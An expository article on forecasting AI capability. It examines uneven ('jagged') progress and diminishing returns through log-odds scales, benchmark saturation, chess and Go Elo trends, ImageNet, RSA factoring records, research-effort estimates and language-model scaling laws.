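# Uneven progress and diminishing returns in AI: what they mean for forecasting capability

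## What uneven progress and diminishing returns mean, and how they are measured

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what computer systems can do, such as playing a game, labelling a photograph, proving a theorem or driving a car. Researchers usually track it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let anyone compare systems on the same tasks. Most of the systems compared today are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models.

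Arguments about how far AI will go, and how soon, rely heavily on two claims. The first is that progress is uneven, meaning that AI improves at different speeds in different tasks. The second is that returns diminish, meaning that gains within a task shrink after an early burst because each further step takes more resources than the last. People often conflate the two ("great at code, but it's hitting a wall"), but either can be true without the other. If translation improved quickly and housework robots improved slowly, each at its own steady pace for twenty years, progress would be very uneven but returns would not diminish. If every task improved at the same rate, with each year's gain half the size of the previous year's, returns would diminish everywhere but progress would be even.

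Uneven progress is also a reason for forecasters not to apply one task's trend to another, while diminishing returns are a reason not to assume that a trend within the same task will continue.

### Where "jagged" comes from

Uneven ability is usually called jaggedness. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media in July 2024. He pointed out that leading models could solve complex maths problems, yet one had just failed to say which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. In remarks that The Indian Express quoted, he added that people's knowledge and problem-solving skills tend to improve together from birth to adulthood. The newspaper credits him with coining the term. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the rest of the exchange. Within minutes, Ethan Mollick, a management professor,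 replied that he and his co-authors had written about a "jagged frontier" the year before, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

Mollick was referring to a 2023 experiment that was not published in a journal until March 2026. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 plus a short training in how to prompt it. About half the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and earned quality grades 32% higher on average than those without AI. The other half had to tell a chief executive which brand to back, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes that changed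 how to interpret it. Of those without AI, 84.5% got this right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a single brand case, which they built and pretested so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. The experiment therefore shows that a sharp boundary existed between tasks that looked equally hard to consultants, but not how common such boundaries were. It also measured how people performed when using the model, which some of them trusted too much, rather than how the model performed alone.

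GPT-4 is long out of date, but a milder form of the contrast remains. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for 18 models on questions like how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% of such questions right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and close variants of the same question.

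Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had already got wrong, so ordinary users will see these failures less often than the figures suggest. This fits Mollick's impression, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, that simple errors were no longer the main problem with Anthropic's newest model and that its gaps were now in taste and judgment. A research paper the model wrote for him ran to 182 pages because it responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything.

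### Uneven levels and uneven rates

All of this evidence concerns how good a model is at various things on one date. Forecasters mostly want to know how quickly those abilities improve, and uneven performance on one date is a poor guide to that.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed an index that makes the difference visible. For each task, take the model's score and count how many standard deviations it lies above or below the human average, with a cap on extreme values. The index is the standard deviation of those numbers across tasks. It equals zero when a model is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind, on everything. Their worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro stood 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles,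 for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, stood at 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91. So the model gained 0.30 in mathematics and 1.49 on the puzzles. Progress was lopsided, and because the weaker skill was the one racing ahead, the levels became more even. (Two tests are far too few to settle whether Gemini became smoother overall. The example only illustrates the method.)

A model can also improve everywhere and remain just as uneven. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks it can answer correctly. Between them it has to guess from the nearest pylons, and the guesses become less reliable as the span grows. Doubling the number of pylons would shrink spans of 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4 metres, but the long span would still be four times the short one, and someone crossing would still spend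 80% of the walk on the riskier span. This would explain why surprising failures persist while average scores rise. However, it assumes that new knowledge arrives evenly, which is doubtful for current systems.

The main reason for doubt is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A computer can easily score a maths answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, but scoring a business plan is much harder. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models this way, with striking results where answers are easy to verify. Progress should therefore be faster on those tasks than on related tasks that are harder to verify.

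A benchmark's average score can hide uneven progress across its questions. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, counted how many distinct, coherent ideas 30 model variants could produce for each of 155 open-ended science questions. Stronger models averaged more ideas, but much of the improvement came from some questions on which they produced many, while they still produced few on others.

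### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on the units. The most useful alternative to the plain percentage is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A 50% chance of success has log-odds of zero, and each added unit multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by about 2.7. A hypothetical model gains exactly one unit every year.

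| Year | Success rate | Gain in percentage points | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | – | 0.02 |
| 2 | 5% | 3 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 13% | 8 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 29% | 16 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 53% | 24 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 75% | 22 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 89% | 14 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 96% | 7 | 23 |
| 9 | 98% | 2 | 62 |

When the log-odds of success rise in a straight line over time, the success rate in percent follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Someone who follows the success rate will therefore report stagnation for the first few years, then a breakthrough, then diminishing returns, even though the log-odds rose at the same rate throughout.

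Percentages are most misleading near the top of the curve. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, though the score rises by only one point. If a job consists of many steps in a row, and each step fails independently, a system that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 34 of them without an error. At 99%, it has an even chance of completing about 69.

Real figures show the same effect. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put success on hour-long software tasks at under 5% in late 2023 and over 40% by the time the report was written. A rise from 5% to 40% is a gain of about 2.5 units of log-odds. Two more gains of that size would take a model from 40% to 89%, and then to 99%. The three gains are equal in log-odds, but in percentage points they are 35, 49 and 10.

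The choice of scale affects whether progress looks uneven just as much as it affects whether returns look diminishing. In the Gemini comparison, puzzle scores improved about five times as fast as maths scores when measured in human standard deviations. But the maths score rose from 13.2 to 14.25 out of 15 and the puzzle score from 41% to 75%, which means Gemini 3 Pro removed about 58% of its predecessor's errors in each. Measured by the share of errors removed, the two skills advanced at about the same speed.

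No scale is correct for every purpose. Percentages matter most when each success is worth the same and failures do little harm, but the error rate matters more when failures do serious harm or a task involves a long chain of steps. Log-odds suit forecasting because they have no floor or ceiling where a trend must flatten, though a real system may not gain a constant amount of log-odds each year. Some critics doubt that any scale of general capability means much.

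Researchers also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in bigger models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether these jumps are real or come from the way researchers measure them. A simple example shows how measurement can produce one. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only when all ten are right, raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99% raises its score on the whole problem from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. For a user who needs the complete answer, the model really has gone from useless to useful, but a forecaster who had tracked accuracy on the individual steps would have had some warning.

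### Returns to what?

"Diminishing returns" also needs an input. Three different ones matter for AI, and people rarely specify which they mean.

The first is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds one unit of log-odds, and that a company doubles its compute every year. The table above shows the result. Progress is steady from year to year, but the returns to compute diminish sharply, since the eighth gain takes 128 times as much additional compute as the first. If the company had used the same technology but added a fixed amount of compute each year, it would have reached about 33% in year nine instead of 98%.

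Research effort, the people and experiments that go into finding better methods, is a separate input. Each new idea may take more researchers than the last, but rapid growth in the field can hide this for a long time. Better methods also increase the capability gained from a unit of compute, so a curve fitted with methods held fixed will show slower progress than the field actually made. Most forecasts are about calendar time, which has no returns of its own. Progress in a given year depends on how quickly the other inputs grow and how much each addition improves capability, so a forecaster can't tell from falling returns to compute alone whether next year's gain will be smaller.

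Inputs can be hard to measure. Mathur and colleagues also looked at compute at the time of use, where a model writes out reasoning before it answers. Turning this reasoning on raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 18 ideas per question to between 31 and 35. OpenAI's o3 has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and all three scored about 25, which Mathur and colleagues read as a plateau. But o3 wrote similar amounts of reasoning text at all three settings, so the similar scores are weak evidence about what more compute would have done.

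### A slowdown, or the end of the test

Scores also flatten when models approach the maximum score on a benchmark. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models statistically and are also near the highest score the test allows. If the scores cluster well below the maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new method may raise scores again. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 were saturated.

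The index used by Akhtar and colleagues compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the statistical noise expected from a test of that size, and it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth 91%, the index is 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two scores are 34% and 30%, it is 0.93. As Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, a test that every model mostly fails can therefore rank as more saturated than one that models answer almost entirely correctly. The 29 benchmarks in the count are those that no longer separate the leading models, whatever the reason.

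Log-odds do not solve this problem, because the formula assumes that 100% is attainable. If 4% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 96%, and its measured progress will flatten on any scale. A harder test of the same skill is a better check. For example, Mint reports that an early model scored 55% on OpenAI's grade-school maths problems, slightly below a group of children aged 9 to 12, and that by 2023 the company's best model solved them easily. Scores on that test had almost no room left to rise, while the models had barely begun to improve on harder mathematics.

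## Chess, Go, factoring and image recognition

Most of the benchmarks people now use to track AI are only a few years old, which is too short to test whether early gains usually give way to smaller ones. Games and factoring have much longer records. Programs have played full games of chess since 1957, and the record of factoring large numbers by computer goes back to the 1970s.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collects records of progress in games, factoring, physics simulations, machine learning, operations research (such as planning production and scheduling staff) and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The rates varied widely. Solvers for one class of planning problem roughly doubled in speed every year, while SAT solvers in a regular competition improved by 5% to 15% a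 year. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies speed by about 1,000, while improving by 10% a year multiplies it by 2.6.

Part of that gap comes from how people chose the examples. The planning problems had attracted attention because solvers were getting faster at them, whereas the competition's problems were a fairer sample. One problem that a SAT researcher picked in hindsight to illustrate progress took half an hour to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001.

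Grace separated the effect of better algorithms from that of faster computers by subtracting an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement. Two versions of the chess program Rybka differed by about 200 rating points on equivalent machines, so software clearly mattered. But when a Swedish rating list moved to computers with faster and more numerous processors, the average program gained 120 points at once. Grace attributed about half of the improvement in both chess and Go to hardware. Across the fields with usable data, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. These numbers are rough, though *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) cites later work that also found an even split for SAT solvers.

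Did the gains shrink? In the SAT competitions, problems that at first took more than 100 seconds became 24% quicker each year, while those that took under a second became only 9% quicker. Any one problem moves from the slow group to the fast group as solvers improve, so returns on that problem probably fall even if the field keeps up its pace by turning to harder ones. (Some of the gap may be luck, since a problem that happened to go badly in one contest will tend to go better in the next.)

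Machine learning had the clearest slowdown. Programs that parse the grammar of sentences scored 60% to 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The slowdown also appears in log-odds, which rose by about 1.0 in the three years between 77% and 90%, then by 0.4 in the next sixteen. The tests were not strictly comparable, but experts had the same impression. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2012 that vision and language software usually reached a plateau well below human ability, after which progress was "extremely difficult and extremely slow". A forecaster who expected that plateau to continue would have been seriously wrong. By 2017, AI Impacts was presenting Grace's figures with a warning that machine learning had since sped up.

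### What a straight Elo line means

Chess researchers measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is rated D points higher, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. These values lie on a logistic curve, so an Elo lead is a measure of log-odds, with about 174 points to one unit of natural log-odds. The scale has no built-in maximum, but a game may have one, since nobody can play better than perfectly.

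Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs with the compute they used. The chess regression has 31 observations, drawn from a history of programs from 1957 to 2019, and measures compute in positions examined per second. The Go regression has 104 observations from 1990 onwards and measures compute in arithmetic operations per second. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess (standard error 16) and 246 more in Go (standard error 24).

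Applied to a chess program that starts with one unit of compute, the regression gives these figures:

| Compute | Elo above the start | Expected score against the starting program | Elo per additional unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 10 | 242 | 80% | 27 |
| 100 | 484 | 94% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 98.5% | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 968 | 99.6% | 0.027 |

Chess programs used about 38% more compute each year and gained about 38 Elo points a year, so their progress looks constant when plotted over time. Relative to compute, however, the returns diminish severely, because each gain of 242 points takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before. The annual gains would have shrunk if compute growth had slowed and nothing else had made up for it.

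This happens because chess programs look ahead through possible moves and evaluate the positions they reach. If each player had ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead, a million. Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern outside games. Weather forecasts for three days ahead, for instance, became about a third of a degree Fahrenheit more accurate with each tenfold increase in compute.

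Compute accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, but algorithms contributed more than the other 12%. Compute and algorithms improved over the same decades, so the 88%, which comes from a regression on compute alone, includes many of the gains from better software. Thompson and colleagues also report that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion, years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer did. Deep Blue's designers estimated that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. At that rate, growing compute explains about 28 of the 38 points gained per year, which leaves about a quarter of the gain for software, while Grace's estimate leaves half.

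Better software probably also kept the line straight. In experiments that Grace describes, a chess program called Belle played copies of itself that searched to different depths. Each extra level of search added around 200 Elo points until the program reached a rating of about 2,000, and fewer after that. Go programs also gained fewer Elo points from each successive doubling of compute. So returns fell even on the Elo scale when the method was held fixed. The long historical line spans several generations of methods, each of which took over as gains from the previous one were shrinking.

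### Go's break in the trend

Go looked far harder for computers than chess. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go.

Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is one unit of the head start given to a weaker player. The rate varied a lot. In a contest that pitted the best program against young players, the smallest head start with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not fall at all over another three years.

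AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined search with neural networks that judged positions and suggested moves. In 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a head start, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. Thompson and colleagues give its successor, AlphaGo Zero, a rating of 5,135, against 3,800 for the top human. Go programs had gained 84 points a year on average, so that lead of 1,335 points equals about 16 years of progress at that rate. The 16-year figure is an underestimate, because the average includes AlphaGo's own results, which raise it.

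Inputs rose sharply along with results. Until then, according to Grace, individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs. DeepMind was a well-funded company laboratory, and AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much compute as Deep Blue, by a rough count of processors. The stone-a-year trend reflected what small teams could do with modest machines and the methods of the time. A forecaster could not have predicted from that trend alone when a large company would take an interest.

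Knowing how much compute programs used would have helped forecasters less in Go than in chess. Compute explains only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, and programs were typically about 400 rating points off the fitted line, compared with 180 in chess. With a 400-point error, a forecaster could expect an even match when the stronger side would take 91% of the match points.

### Image recognition and the limits of ImageNet

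In the annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer was correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. In 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that got about 15% of the photographs wrong. The other entrants got about 25% wrong, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun recalled in an email that Grace quotes. He attributed the win to a well-established method, run very efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs), and months of trying out refinements.

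The winning error rate then fell to about 12% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014, 3.6% in 2015, 3.0% in 2016 and 2.3% in 2017, when the contest ended. The annual gain shrank from about five percentage points in 2014 to less than one in 2016 and 2017. The slowdown was milder when measured as a share of remaining errors. The 2015 winner removed nearly half of the previous winner's errors, the 2016 winner about a sixth, and the 2017 winner about a quarter.

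Researchers went on using ImageNet with a stricter rule that allows only one guess, and by 2022 the best models had levelled off at about 91%. Flaws in the test explained much of the remaining 9%. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in the standard test set were wrong. That would limit a perfect model to about 94%, so label errors could account for two-thirds of the gap. In 2022, Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues checked top models' mistakes by hand, using a subset of photographs for which earlier reviewers had listed every acceptable label. The best models scored over 97% on this subset, and nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be correct answers.

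The late flattening was therefore mostly due to a ceiling in the test. The cause of the slowdown in 2016 and 2017 is less clear. A model allowed five guesses has several chances to match a faulty or debatable label, so some of that slowdown may have been real.

Networks also continued to need less compute to reach a given accuracy, a form of progress that accuracy scores don't measure. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to results at many levels of accuracy and estimated that better algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months. They also concluded that better algorithms had contributed about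 as much to progress as growing compute, which is close to what Grace had found in older fields.

The 95% interval for the halving time is wide, from 4 to 25 months. Over five years, a halving time of nine months would cut the compute requirement about 100-fold, compared with about fivefold at 25 months and more than 30,000-fold at 4 months. Some of the fastest gains came when people competed directly on speed and cost. Dorner mentions an entry in one such competition that cut the time to train a network to a set accuracy on ImageNet from ten days to 18 minutes within a year and made training over nine times cheaper.

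### The factoring record stalls, then falls twice

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such products as a public challenge. Grace found that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year. As with Elo, this linear growth required exponentially more compute. The processing time spent on record numbers rose about 10,000-fold after 1990.

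The trend did not last. The record stood at 768 bits (232 digits) in 2010, and nobody beat it until a French and American team reached 795 bits in December 2019. Better algorithms let the team use much less compute than earlier records had suggested, according to *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*. A few months later the team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) put the work at 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core, which the team spread over tens of thousands of machines. The public record stayed at 829 bits for more than six years.

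On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarised his technical report. Lu used the general number field sieve, the standard method for numbers this size, rather than a new algorithm. It chooses polynomials, searches for billions of relations (the sieving), and then solves an enormous system of equations to turn those relations into factors. Lu took the same open-source program that the 2020 team had used and moved its heaviest parts to GPUs. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped to write and optimise the code, tune the settings and organise the runs. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and the main run lasted two weeks. PostQuantum.com reported that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19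 September with Claude's help.

The pause in factoring records between 2020 and 2026 seems to have been mainly due to a lack of effort rather than greater difficulty. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250, and that it was "certainly feasible" though not easy. If computers double in power every two years, as they traditionally have, hardware improvements alone would have made them about nine times as powerful between the two records. The prize contest had also ended in 2007, and the records came in bursts, two within months in 2019–20 and two within weeks in 2026.

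Lu estimated that his changes made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known approach. Sieving took over three-quarters of his GPU time, so without the changes the job might have cost around $3 million, a lot to spend on factoring a number that isn't used to protect anything. Skilled engineering was probably the scarce input, and coding agents made it cheaper.

A forecaster who had extended the trend of 5.5 digits a year from 2010 would have expected a record of about 320 digits by 2026. The actual record is 270 digits, even after the two records set in September. The shortfall is due more to how few people were working on the problem than to the limits of factoring. A forecaster who instead assumed that the six-year pause marked a limit would have been proved wrong twice in one month. The mathematics may also advance again. Google Research published new results on factoring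 algorithms on 25 November, although *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) notes that they do not break RSA.

### How much progress does research effort buy?

If the amount of effort can explain a pause, a forecaster would like to know how much progress a given amount of effort buys. Economists often use a formula from Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of a technology and I is the research going into it. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once, β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology improves, and θ is a constant. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. When research and efficiency both grow exponentially, efficiency grows r times as fast as research. If r is 0.5, for example, and research grows 10% a year, efficiency grows 5% a year.

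Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made the best-known case that ideas are getting harder to find in a 2020 study of the US economy and several industries. They estimated r at about 0.32 for the economy as a whole. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed those data and also estimated r for five software fields. For each estimate, the last column below shows how much research must grow with every doubling of efficiency to keep the doublings coming at a steady pace.

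| Field | Measure of research | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Research growth per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Number of researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 | 16-fold |
| Stockfish (chess) | Test runs per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 2.3-fold |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.9-fold |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.6-fold |
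| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.5-fold |
| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 1.2-fold |

The ranges are 90% intervals. On these figures, ideas get harder to find in software too, but far more slowly than in the economy as a whole. An r of 1 is the threshold above which software that did its own research would improve at an accelerating rate. Only the SAT interval lies entirely above 1.

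The low estimate for the US economy is less certain than its standard error suggests. The standard error assumes that more research speeds up progress, which Erdil and colleagues could not establish from the data. Research and productivity both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data are about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent observations.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has the best data. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other, and they publish both the number of tests and the resulting Elo gains. Erdil and colleagues converted Elo into efficiency by treating a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. The data do indicate that more testing brought faster progress. But a simpler method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%), gives an r of 2.4, which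 is nearly three times their estimate and on the other side of the threshold. The simpler method works when both quantities grow steadily, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

The other four software estimates each combine a single average rate of improvement, measured over 4 to 21 years, with prior assumptions about λ and β. The number of authors is also a crude measure of research, since it leaves out the compute they used for experiments. In every field, fast progress may be a cause of growth in the number of researchers as well as a result of it, because researchers tend to join fields that are already moving fast.

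## Language models: falling returns to compute, growing capability

Language models provide unusually good data on how compute affects performance, because their developers ran hundreds of small experiments to measure this before paying for large ones. The first stage of building such a model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Researchers track the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 25%, its loss would be 1.39. At 50% it would be 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

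### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They also varied the shape of the networks and how much text a model could see at once. Shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Model size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a power law in each of them as long as the other two were plentiful. For compute, spent as efficiently as possible, the fitted formula was:

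loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute, and halving it again takes another million-fold increase.

Under the formula, the loss would approach zero with enough compute. That can't be right, since nobody can predict with certainty how a stranger will finish a sentence. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must eventually flatten, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

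They also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

### A better recipe and an estimated floor

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that the advice was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Training adjusts a model in large steps early on and small ones at the end, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of step sizes for every run. This made training on less text look worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length. When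 Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2-fold each for ten times the compute.

They summarised their results in a formula with three terms, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the irreducible loss, an estimate of how unpredictable the text would remain for a perfect predictor. The second comes from the model's limited size and the third from its limited training data. To test the recipe, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters. The formula gives these values for the two:

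| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Enlarging Gopher would have improved it very little, but training it on more data would still have brought good returns. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

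When parameters and tokens grow together, the formula implies that ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss (everything above 1.69), and that halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kaplan's million-fold, because Kaplan's exponent applies to the total loss, including the part that cannot fall. Ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the total loss by less than 4%.

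These constants are rough. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the formula gives an optimum of 4.1 trillion training tokens, while another of the team's methods gives 1.7 trillion.

### Small gains in loss, large gains in ability

Chinchilla's loss was about 3% lower than Gopher's by the formula. Yet its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, was more than seven points higher, at 67.5%. The improvement was also uneven. Chinchilla scored 70% in anatomy compared with Gopher's 56%, but it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% and Gopher 37%. (Some subjects have only about 100 questions, so chance may explain the drops.)

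Part of the explanation is that the loss has a floor it cannot fall below, so a fall from 1.99 to 1.94 is only 3% of the total loss but 19% of the reducible loss. The loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Any decent model can fill in the "of" in "United States of America", but whether a long calculation is correct may depend on a few digits.

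Length matters too, because small gains in accuracy per step compound over a long chain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula for the number of steps a model can complete without an error half the time, if it gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent:

steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps completed half the time |
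|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

A benchmark of single steps would show almost no progress in the last two rows, although each row multiplies the length of the task by ten. The apparent slowdown would mislead someone who wants whole tasks done.

However, doubling the number of steps a model can complete still requires halving its error rate per step, because at high accuracy the two are inversely proportional. If the error rate per step fell only as slowly as the loss in Kaplan's scaling law, ten times the compute would increase the number of steps by just 12%. For task length to keep doubling at regular intervals, error rates have to keep halving at the same intervals, and developers need more than extra pretraining compute to achieve that.

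### What happens in a long chain

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task with trivial steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own, so any failure was a failure to carry out instructions.

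All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test were nearly perfect on the first step. But even for the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. A fall that low in 15 turns corresponds to a steady accuracy of about 95.5%.

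However, accuracy fell as the task went on, and earlier errors made later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues found out why accuracy fell by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When they made all the earlier answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, so the length of the history did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

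Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue a pattern. The models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

Another test measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time when given the whole list at once. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per word, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would produce an 18-fold difference in length.

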